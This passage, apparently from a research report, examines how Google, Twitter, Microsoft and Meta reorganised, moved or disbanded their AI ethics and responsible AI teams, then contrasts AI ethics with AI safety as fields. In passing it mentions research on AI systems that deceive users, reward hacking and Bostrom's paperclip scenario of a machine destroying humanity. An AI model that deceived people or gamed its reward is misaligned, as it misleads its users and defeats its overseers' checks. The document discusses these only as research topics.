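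The team therefore had a real but limited claim to the problem. It diagnosed the problem, and the company held back a product it could have sold, but executives made the final decision on difficult cases. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* also mentions separate review arrangements for health, cloud computing and consumer hardware. Digital Watch reports that most teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation. Google said in 2023 that it reviewed every generative AI project, so the rule may have been stricter for those.

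Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the clearest example of a veto. Google had built two models, Imagen and Parti, that generate pictures from text. Reviewers foresaw deepfakes, pornography and demeaning stereotypes, and at first the company stopped the models from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried them were disappointed, especially because competitors' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people as long as their faces weren't photorealistic. It still didn't release Imagen to the public, partly because early tests found a bias towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes in pictures of people at work.

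A year later Google reconsidered photorealistic pictures of people. It weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the value of cheap, high-quality pictures to small businesses and creators, and this time chose to offer the technology with filters and strict testing. The safeguards had probably improved, but OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the two decisions, and a veto is much weaker if it lasts only until competitors sell something similar.

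### The Ethical AI team and the right to publish

Google's best-known AI ethicists worked on a separate research team called Ethical AI. Margaret Mitchell started it in 2017, after two colleagues asked to work under her, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead the next year. Gebru was known for research showing that some facial recognition products performed poorly on darker skin. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* describes a team that was highly regarded outside Google but had little authority within it. The article is based on interviews with more than a dozen academics and current and former employees.

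The team did its own research and advised product staff, who could ignore the advice. Mitchell asked colleagues to say "facial analysis" instead of the less accurate term "facial recognition", but they did not take the request seriously until she brought in people two levels above her. In 2020 Gebru wanted to use data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to study whether skin tone affected how well its system detected pedestrians. Google's lawyers told the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed.

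Publishing gave the team some of the influence it lacked inside Google, and another chance to win arguments it had lost there. Gebru told Bloomberg that "sometimes our strategy was to get papers out externally", because outside attention could change things at Google. Google's control over publication therefore directly threatened the team's influence.

In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru refused and set conditions, saying she would find a suitable last day if the company could not meet them. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not meet them and was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, sooner than Gebru had proposed. Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her. Dean publicly defended the decision, saying that the paper ignored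 too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and that Google had not had the usual time to review it. Several researchers replied that the company enforced its review deadline unevenly, and the co-authors said they had shown the paper to others at Google.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems, and fired her five weeks later. The company accused her of taking business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been forwarding her past emails with Gebru about their experiences of discrimination. Both women blamed a sexist and racist culture for their exclusion from meetings and emails about AI ethics. Google said that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg were inaccurate and that it investigated all allegations. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*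 (2021) states only that "a prominent researcher left", and that the company had since made its research reviews more consistent and appointed specialists to handle sensitive departures.

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Ethical AI and its other fairness teams under Croak, an engineering vice president who had been working on site reliability. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers. Croak said the field was full of conflict and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

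The Ethical AI team lost control over its findings. Cost-cutting does not explain these events, since Google told Bloomberg that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and was still expanding the work. Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. He also told researchers who raised a problem to offer solutions, although Google said he expected them only to discuss existing techniques. Waymo let the pedestrian study proceed but kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it. Lawyers therefore gained more from the affair than alignment researchers or trust and safety staff. The Ethical AI team bore most of the blame, since it lost both its leaders, but Dean's approval rating among his staff on diversity and inclusion also fell by 27 percentage points.

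### Into compliance, then trust and safety

Responsible Innovation remained largely intact during this period. In 2022 Google enlarged the team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, calling this a sign that its governance was maturing. According to BTW Media, the office was part of global affairs, so the people who applied the Principles worked in the same division as the lobbyists well before the 2026 dispute.

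The team relied heavily on volunteers. In 2022, 423 employees in 98 offices served as "Principles Pioneers", who helped the team's testers look for unfairness and other harms. They volunteered through a scheme that lets staff spend up to a day a week on a project of their choice. If all of them had used the full day, they would have done the work of about 85 full-time people, almost three times as many as the team had in early 2024.

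Generative AI then increased the workload, and Google more than doubled its Principles reviews in 2023, to over 500. To handle the volume, it made the reviews part of enterprise risk management, its general system for controlling business risks, and checked early product designs against laws, standards and the Principles in one process. This was sensible, but it made the judgements more routine, which weakened the team's claim to the work.

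Google's definitions of harm were also changing. By the end of 2023 it had a single content policy for all its generative AI products, which banned child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, obscenity, dangerous content and spam. Nearly all of these categories were familiar from social media moderation, so trust and safety's categories had reached generative AI before the department acquired the reviewers. The policy also covered unfair bias, but the guidelines mostly called for neutral answers or a range of perspectives. The Ethical AI team's interest in how well a system works for different groups of people does not fit easily into such a policy.

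In January 2024 Gennai left suddenly and Google split the team. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that about 90 per cent of its members moved to trust and safety and the rest stayed. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the Principles, left for Salesforce the same month. A Google spokesman said the change would bring responsible AI into an established trust and safety programme and extend it across the company. He declined to explain how the reviews would work afterwards.

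Google's case has some merit, because reviewers who work beside trust and safety staff should be better at predicting what will go wrong after a launch. Nobody reported layoffs, so saving money was probably not the purpose. Most of the specialists kept their jobs, but there is little evidence that they gained more say over products, as real integration would require. The team lost its founder and its leading ethicist in the same month, and employees did not know who would do the reviews. The most likely result is what Abbott calls subordination, with a small group of ethics specialists working under managers whose main experience is in policing abuse.

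### Closer to the models

In April 2023 Google merged Brain, its main AI research group, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, the executive in charge of technology and society, according to Fortune (2023). For a year, many of Google's fairness researchers therefore worked in a different division from the people training its most important models.

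In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in a memo, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams would move to DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, where Google was investing more in AI testing. He argued that the changes would clarify who was accountable at each stage and help staff use what they learned from products to improve models. The result was close to the division of labour that Kelley and colleagues describe, in which responsible AI works on the model and trust and safety handles operations.

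The April 2024 transfer is the best evidence for Google's claim that it was integrating the work. Researchers who sit with the model builders can suggest different training data or methods, while those outside can often only comment on a finished model. But Pichai wrote the memo mainly to simplify decisions and speed up execution, and he was consolidating model development at the same time. He also told employees that work was not a place to "debate politics". Employee protest had helped to create the Responsible Innovation team, so he was warning against one of the ways ethics staff had gained support.

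In 2025 Google rewrote the Principles under three headings, which Principles.design's *Google AI Principles* lists as bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* gives one employee's reasons for resigning in 2026, among them that the restrictions in a Google contract were even weaker than OpenAI's. It also describes a wider failure of institutions to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure. The essay covers only one departure, and its account of private conversations cannot be checked. The change to the Principles matters more for the reviewers, because they can enforce a ban on weapons far more easily than a promise of "appropriate human oversight".

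Much of the vocabulary now came from risk management. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is organised around the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, describes two main routes to release. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications built on those models go through separate launch systems and central expert reviews. A team specialising in content also carried out more than 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025. The company lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the key areas for content policy. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include unfair bias, the second of the original Principles.

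### Out to global affairs

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chair. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. He did not inherit the chief executive title and would report to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence to Google's headquarters in California.

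Google's next Gemini model was late at the time and trailed competitors in areas such as coding, and co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging staff to move faster, according to the Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). The day after the announcement, staff learned that several "nontechnical" teams would move from DeepMind to corporate Google.

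Late that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people was moving from DeepMind to global affairs. Its reporter, Erin Woo, based the story on an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a short summary in an e-commerce newsletter. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

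The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Despite its name, it does some AI safety work. It is unclear how many of its members came from Google Research in 2024.

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions concern about the team's ability to detect threats. Some members asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them influence safety across its models and products.

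The staff have the better argument on access. Testers need a model well before its release, and they often need a version without safety filters to find out what it can do. Google can arrange this across divisions, and it already gives early access to outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute. However, outside testers see only what the developer chooses to show them, while a colleague in the same laboratory may hear informally about an unexpected capability before anyone thinks to test for it. Pichai used much the same reasoning when he moved responsible AI teams closer to the models in 2024, and Google has not publicly explained why that reasoning no longer applies to this team.

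The argument about independence is more evenly balanced. Inside DeepMind, the testers worked for the organisation whose models they were judging, and Kavukcuoglu, who has to deliver Gemini, now has the final say on the laboratory's major decisions. Companies often keep auditors away from the managers they audit for this reason. But global affairs represents Google to governments, some of which are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, and a finding that a Gemini model could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for its lobbyists. The team has swapped pressure from the product schedule for pressure from the company's political interests. Reporting to Alphabet's board would avoid more of both pressures.

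No report of the move mentions job cuts, so the team has apparently kept its staff. Its influence over releases is harder to judge. In February, the forum at DeepMind had the power to approve models. If it still does, the testers need a seat on it, or a rule that their findings can stop a launch, to influence releases. The categories they apply come partly from Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Whoever revises those thresholds will decide which test results count as alarming. The move could also expose the team to more blame. If a Gemini model contributes to a disaster, global affairs, where the testers now work, will probably have to explain the failure to governments.

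### What stayed with the model builders

The accounts of the move say that research groups remained in DeepMind but do not name them. Google's 2026 report gives a fair idea of the alignment work done alongside model development. Part of this work is training models to follow the company's safety policies, through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its answers. Google can hardly move this training to global affairs, because it is part of making the model. DeepMind's researchers also study longer-term problems, including systems that deceive their users and how AI can help people supervise other AI.

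Alignment researchers at Google are therefore in a strong position, though not because they persuaded the company that the harms they study matter most. Weapons testing and research on users' mental health left the laboratory too. The dividing line seems to have been between people who change a model and people who assess it. Calling the departing teams "nontechnical" reinforces that division, whether or not anyone intended it as boundary work, but the description is odd if it covers specialists who test for nuclear and biological risks. If these specialists find that a model gives dangerous help, they have to persuade another division to retrain it, whereas alignment researchers can retrain it themselves with methods that also make the product more useful.

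The drawback of staying close to the product is that the same managers who want better models decide how much time and computing power alignment research gets. They are unlikely to cut training that makes Gemini follow instructions, but research on how future systems might deceive people is easier to postpone, especially when the next model is already late. Reuters reported that some of the leaders who left DeepMind in August had given their staff unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and that Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects.

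## Layoffs of ethics teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta broke up four teams that worked on the ethics of their products. None of the teams had more than about 40 people. *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a *Financial Times* article republished by Creatori di Futuro, reported that the industry's tens of thousands of layoffs included dozens of responsible AI staff. The cuts attracted attention mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its larger competitors were soon rushing out AI products with fewer specialists to examine them.

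### Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's 18-person Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which tried to make the company's algorithms fairer and easier to understand. For example, the team worked on Twitter's photo-cropping software, which appeared to favour white faces. It also ran a "bias bounty" that offered prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate bias in Twitter's systems.

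In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk laid off Chowdhury and all but one member of her team, according to a *Washington Post* article that Prasashan reprinted. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter laid off about 3,700 people in all, and The Quint lists the human rights team among those eliminated.

Fortune (2023) is probably wrong to report that Twitter's ethics team was laid off days before everyone else, which would suggest that somebody had singled it out. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members of the team. In Chowdhury's, dated 4 November, she appears to be locked out of her email on what she calls "layoff eve".

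Chowdhury has given both a financial and a political explanation. She told the *Post* that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". In a comment published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she complained that people mistook scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Her appeal to science is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it separates the team from the activists its critics grouped it with. Musk was also cutting trust and safety staff and restoring banned accounts at the time, so politics may well have affected which teams he cut.

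Twitter no longer had a working press office and did not tell reporters who would take over the team's work. It seems to have abandoned the work rather than given it to another occupation.

### Microsoft

Several groups at Microsoft worked on responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply them. A former member of the team told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

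Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the fullest account of how Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team. The team had about 30 employees at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do while they could still change it.

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn text into pictures. Testers typed in an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, and got images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team warned that complaints from artists would damage Microsoft's brand, and suggested either blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees say Microsoft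 did neither before launching the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made smaller changes than the team had proposed.

The same month, a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told them that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused, but he said that the team was "evolving" and that individual product teams would take on more of its work. Most members moved to other jobs at Microsoft, and those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them that the team was closing. The closure was part of the 10,000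 layoffs Microsoft had announced in January, and the *Financial Times* dates it to that month.

Microsoft said publicly that its investment in responsible AI was growing and that hundreds of people worked on it. It said that closing the team had eliminated fewer than ten jobs and that some former members had moved to its other responsible AI groups. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, said that the company had "worked hard to institutionalise" the work. All this may be accurate, but in a recorded private meeting Montgomery gave speed as the reason. His explanation deserves more weight because he was not trying to reassure the public.

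The Office of Responsible AI survived, probably because its work was easier to defend. Every product team can use a general rule, and the company can show it to customers and regulators. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, finds that regulation is one of responsible AI staff's most powerful arguments, especially in companies with established legal and compliance departments. A memo about one product, by contrast, gives managers a reason to delay a launch and can help someone suing the company. The Ethics and Society team had written that few artists had likely consented to their work being used in training, and in February 2023 Getty Images sued the maker of a similar image generator over its training data.

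The result resembles what Abbott called intellectual jurisdiction, with the Office controlling the rules and others applying them. But those others were increasingly product teams with launch deadlines to meet.

### Meta's two teams

Meta's Responsible Innovation team advised product staff on the harm that new features might do to society. It had about 20 members, including engineers, ethicists and people with a background in civil rights. According to PC Gamer, the team once advised Facebook Dating not to include a race filter. A product team can follow such advice with little work if it comes before they have built the feature.

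Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation Team in September 2022, saying that it remained committed to the team's goals. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* says that the company gave no reason, but Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team”* (2022) reports that Meta thought the money would be better spent on teams devoted to particular issues. Most members were supposed to continue similar work elsewhere in the company, although Meta did not guarantee them jobs, according to a CNET report reproduced in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*.

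A separate Responsible AI team worked on Meta's algorithms. It grew from about 30 people to nearly 40, then shrank to an estimated 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of a *Business Insider* report. The team published more than 20 "system cards", documents that explain how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram, though some insiders thought it took too long to produce them. After Meta's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, left the company, the team merged with one working on social impact and lost staff. It also began to focus more on compliance, which one insider described as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti thought this change was reasonable.

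In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team too. Most members joined the generative AI team, which Meta had set up that February, and the rest went to AI infrastructure, Verdict reports. The company said this would help it "better scale to meet our future needs". Of the four closures, this one fits the idea of integration best, since the specialists moved next to the people building Meta's most important new products. Google used the same argument when it transferred its responsible AI researchers to DeepMind five months later. The influence the Meta staff gained depends on how much time they could still spend on fairness and transparency under managers with products to launch.

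### Automated risk reviews

After Meta closed these teams, staff who specialised in privacy and integrity still reviewed the risks of new features before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision that listed the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. However, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

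In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automated reviews had reduced the need for those jobs. Its company-wide layoffs in May 2026 also included integrity staff.

Software may well handle routine reviews faster and more consistently than people. A questionnaire with a question about racial data would catch a race filter immediately. But it would probably miss a harm that nobody had written a question about, and looking for unexpected harms had been the Responsible Innovation team's job. The product team also describes its own project on the form, so the people who want to launch a feature supply the facts used to judge it. Specialists now have less chance to notice what the product team left out.

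### Why the teams were vulnerable

Well before the layoffs, researchers had noticed how weak these jobs were. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd wrote about Silicon Valley's "ethics owners", the employees companies had made responsible for ethical problems. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2019 study identified three beliefs in technology companies that conflicted with this work: faith in technical solutions, in meritocracy and in the market. Deng and colleagues note in their own summary that some practitioners had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for bias. A team with those instructions is most valuable during a scandal, so its budget is hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong.

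Rakova, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners about what helped and hindered responsible AI work. According to Ahlawat and colleagues' summary of the study, the main obstacles were weak decision-making, for which nobody was accountable, and projects chosen haphazardly, usually in reaction to events. Someone in Chowdhury's position at Twitter could therefore have a public reputation and a capable team but no secure place in the company's decisions.

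To study daily work more closely, Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who felt most at risk may therefore be missing from the study.

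The interviewees found most of their colleagues friendly, but had difficulties because of how companies set priorities. Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted changes that would delay a launch. Companies also judged staff by numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable number. When they showed engineers a tool for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often no law or research specified one. An intern at one company had to look for proof that it would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by slowing them down, but he never saw convincing proof. He also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what the company had already tried.

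Without formal authority, these employees depended on persuasion and personal contacts. The study's main finding about the job is that individuals bore the risk. One man, whom the study calls Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, with no protection if he did. Many interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and they mentioned Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Such work is easily lost in a reorganisation, because if a company moves or dismisses the person who knows which engineers will listen, a replacement has to start again.

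Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed their 26 practitioners between February and July 2023, around the time Microsoft closed its team. The interviewees had worked at eight companies, and five of them did the work as contractors or volunteers. The practitioners spent much of their time building relationships with product teams, and often ended up working with whoever was personally interested. They succeeded most when they presented ethics as compliance or quality control. The study's title, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, refers to the narrow range of changes they could achieve that way.

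The Bing memo suggests that presenting an ethical objection as a business risk can still fail to persuade a company. The Ethics and Society team objected on ethical grounds that a machine was copying artists without their consent, but the memo mainly warned of damage to Microsoft's brand. According to the employees, Microsoft still rejected both main remedies. Market share in search was worth far more to the company, which told investors that each percentage point it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

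### What later studies change

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers, published between 2019 and August 2025, that used interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods with people in industry. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many describe teams as understaffed, and some find the jobs of designers, user researchers and policy specialists especially insecure. Practitioners also complain of burnout from having to work beyond their formal roles.

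The review also found that before about 2023, work such as testing for bias usually depended on a motivated individual, while later studies more often describe regular procedures, specialist job titles and internal audits. A few mention performance targets for documenting models. Some companies now regularly use fairness toolkits, which practitioners in the early studies had barely heard of. Responsible AI work in industry therefore continued after the layoffs and became more formal.

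Some of this apparent progress may reflect who took part in the studies. Researchers can most easily find people who still have responsible AI jobs, so companies that abolished the work will tend to drop out of later samples. Ahlawat and colleagues reduced this problem by including people who had left the work within the previous three years. The strongest evidence that attitudes changed comes from a study by Vaast, cited in the review, which interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought companies were taking AI ethics more seriously, but greater awareness does not show that anyone had gained authority. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, yet the review describes lack of organisational support as perhaps the most salient problem in the entire literature.

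### General layoffs

If general cost-cutting explains the closures, the ethics teams should have lost staff at roughly the same rate as their companies. The comparison below includes Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, which cut its responsible AI team in March 2023.

| Team | Staff lost | Company-wide cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | All but one of 18 | Almost half |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | The last seven or so, after most of the others had moved to new jobs | 10,000 people, a little under 5 per cent |
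| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Team of about 20 dissolved; most members expected to stay at Meta | First mass layoffs came two months later |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Fell from nearly 40 to about 25 | 13 per cent in November 2022, then a second round in 2023 |
| Twitch, responsible AI | All of a handful | About 400 of 2,500, or 16 per cent |

If Twitter had cut its ethics team at the company-wide rate, about nine people would have remained. The seven people Microsoft laid off made up more than a fifth of their team even at its largest, well above the company-wide rate. The difference is smaller for Meta's Responsible AI team. If Meta's 2023 layoffs matched those of 2022, as *The Wall Street Journal* expected at the time, the company cut about a quarter of its workforce in total. At that rate, the team would have lost nine or ten people. It lost about 14, some of whom may have left by choice.

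These comparisons are less conclusive than they look, because companies often cut whole teams, so a team of 18 is likely to lose nearly everyone or nobody. Meta's layoffs in November 2022 also eliminated Probability, a research group of about 50 people that worked on machine learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reports. That group's job was not to restrain products. The press also had more reason to write about ethics teams that companies closed than about those they kept, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

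Cost-cutting therefore plausibly explains when most of the cuts happened, but not why managers chose these teams. This explanation is weakest for Meta's Responsible Innovation team, which closed before the mass layoffs, and for the first cut at Microsoft, in which most people kept their jobs. Montgomery told his staff that the Microsoft cut was due to pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly.

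### Working inside product teams

Microsoft and Meta both suggested that ethics work would do more good inside product teams than in a central group. Much of the evidence for this comes from ethics staff. One of them told Ahlawat and colleagues that a central team with its own engineers and designers "had no actual responsibility for any product", so it had to look for products to work on. Staff who sit within engineering groups hear about new projects earlier and can plan for them. Ali and colleagues found that advice worked best when a product was still an idea. Teams that asked for a review after training their model had to rush to make corrections just before launch, if corrections were possible at all. Even Chowdhury told the *Post* that closer integration could have advantages if companies were serious about it.

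An embedded specialist, however, may report to the manager whose launch the specialist wants to delay. Dave found it stressful to bring bad news, and it would be harder still if the people receiving it also decided his pay. A central team cannot remove this pressure, but it can give its members a boss whose targets do not depend on the launch. Companies could combine the two arrangements by placing specialists in product teams while a central office hires them, judges their work and supports them in disputes.

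The *Financial Times* was told that Twitch had made every team working on AI products accountable for bias. But a former member of its responsible AI team told the *Post* that the other employees who had worked on the issue as part of their jobs had moved to other subjects. The teams accountable for bias may therefore have had nobody with time to study it.

Ordinary engineers are also likely to make mistakes if they do this work without help. Some practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed tried to remove bias against women by deleting the data on sex, which does not work if other data, such as job history, still reveal it. Others ran every fairness test in a toolkit without understanding the tests, then picked results to justify their model. More than 120 of the papers found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. Training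 and better tools can help, and teams like Ethics and Society had been providing them.

Some product managers may not see a problem. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was "well-managed" and that ethical issues rarely came up close to a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

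The case for embedding specialists in product teams is therefore strong when they join early and have time for the work and some protection. Microsoft and Meta can claim to have done part of this, because most of the specialists stayed. But neither company has shown that those specialists gained more say over products, and Meta later automated many routine review decisions.

### Who gained the work

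The ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta lost jurisdiction mostly to product managers and compliance staff. There is no sign that alignment researchers took over the teams' tests for bias. Microsoft's product teams gained more control over how to apply the company's principles, while Meta's Responsible AI team was already working to legal priorities before the company broke it up. Lawyers similarly gained influence over Google's ethics researchers in 2021.

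Alignment researchers were gaining ground at other companies. In March 2023 OpenAI told the *Post* that it was expanding its teams for "policy research, alignment and trust and safety". The company was becoming much more important, partly because Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into so many products. An occupation can gain influence without taking jobs from a rival if the companies that employ its members grow faster. Chowdhury objected to the attention given to more distant dangers. She said a company selling chatbots would have to work out how to stop a bank's chatbot from using racial slurs before it faced those dangers.

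It is difficult to say whether companies are now hiring more responsible AI staff than before the cuts. The job postings analysed in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* provide a partial baseline. Between March 2020 and March 2022, its researchers searched three job websites every two months, added vacancies from mailing lists, and found 79 that fitted their criteria. They sorted these into seven occupations, including engineer, data scientist, manager and policy analyst. They were studying skills and did not try to measure the whole market.

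Deng and colleagues found a similar range of specialist roles in studies from 2023 to 2025, and some improvement in staffing, though practitioners still reported far fewer people working on responsible AI than on building models. The review does not count vacancies, and it covers no research published after August 2025, so it misses Meta's cuts to its risk staff that October and all of 2026. The evidence up to 2025 suggests that responsible AI jobs had become better defined since the layoffs, but it does not show that there were more of them.

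## AI ethics and AI safety as rival research fields

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, the fields behind responsible AI and alignment work, compete for grants, students and the attention of governments, but seldom for control of a product. They also disagree about which harms from AI matter most. In Abbott's theory, such arguments matter a lot because an occupation relies on its abstract knowledge to defend its work inside a company.

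### How AI ethics formed

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations began using AI systems in practice. AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society, and gained momentum as these systems caused harm that researchers could document. One example is wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, which Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist in both fields, mentioned in an interview on the podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*).

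The field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), began in 2018. At FAccT that year, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini presented a study that tested face analysis software already on sale and compared its error rates for different groups of people. Many later studies copied this method.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the ideas of AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. Researchers in the field usually attribute a system's failures to the institutions and history behind it as well as to its code, so their remedies include regulation, audits and giving the people affected a say in the design.

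### How AI safety built its institutions

AI safety began with an argument about machines that did not yet exist. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds an early version in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his writing persuaded many of today's researchers to enter the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the best-known thought experiment, about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could wipe out humanity without malice, because people and everything they depend on would be raw material for more paperclips.

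In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose authors included two future founders of Anthropic, turned such worries into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another was how people can supervise a system when they cannot check all of its work.

Much of the money and many of the recruits in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members are longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermists consider human extinction far worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent all future lives.

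*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. Eventually the student notices that the same community is influencing companies, journalists and governments. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have fused, so outsiders need to understand both to judge its advice.

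Ahmed told Overthink that when the research began in 2022, the community was fairly small but very well funded by philanthropies and technology billionaires. It had set up its own nonprofits, think tanks and polling organisations, which supplied the media and policymakers with figures on how many people feared AI. The community survived the loss of one large donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who went bankrupt that year and whose Future Fund closed.

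The study describes AI safety in detail but deliberately leaves AI ethics aside, so it cannot show that safety researchers are unusually close-knit. AI ethics also has its own conferences, institutes and standard texts. Two of the five researchers, Ahlawat and Winecoff, had interviewed responsible AI staff for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Ahmed made clear in the interview that she considers much of the talk about extinction hype.

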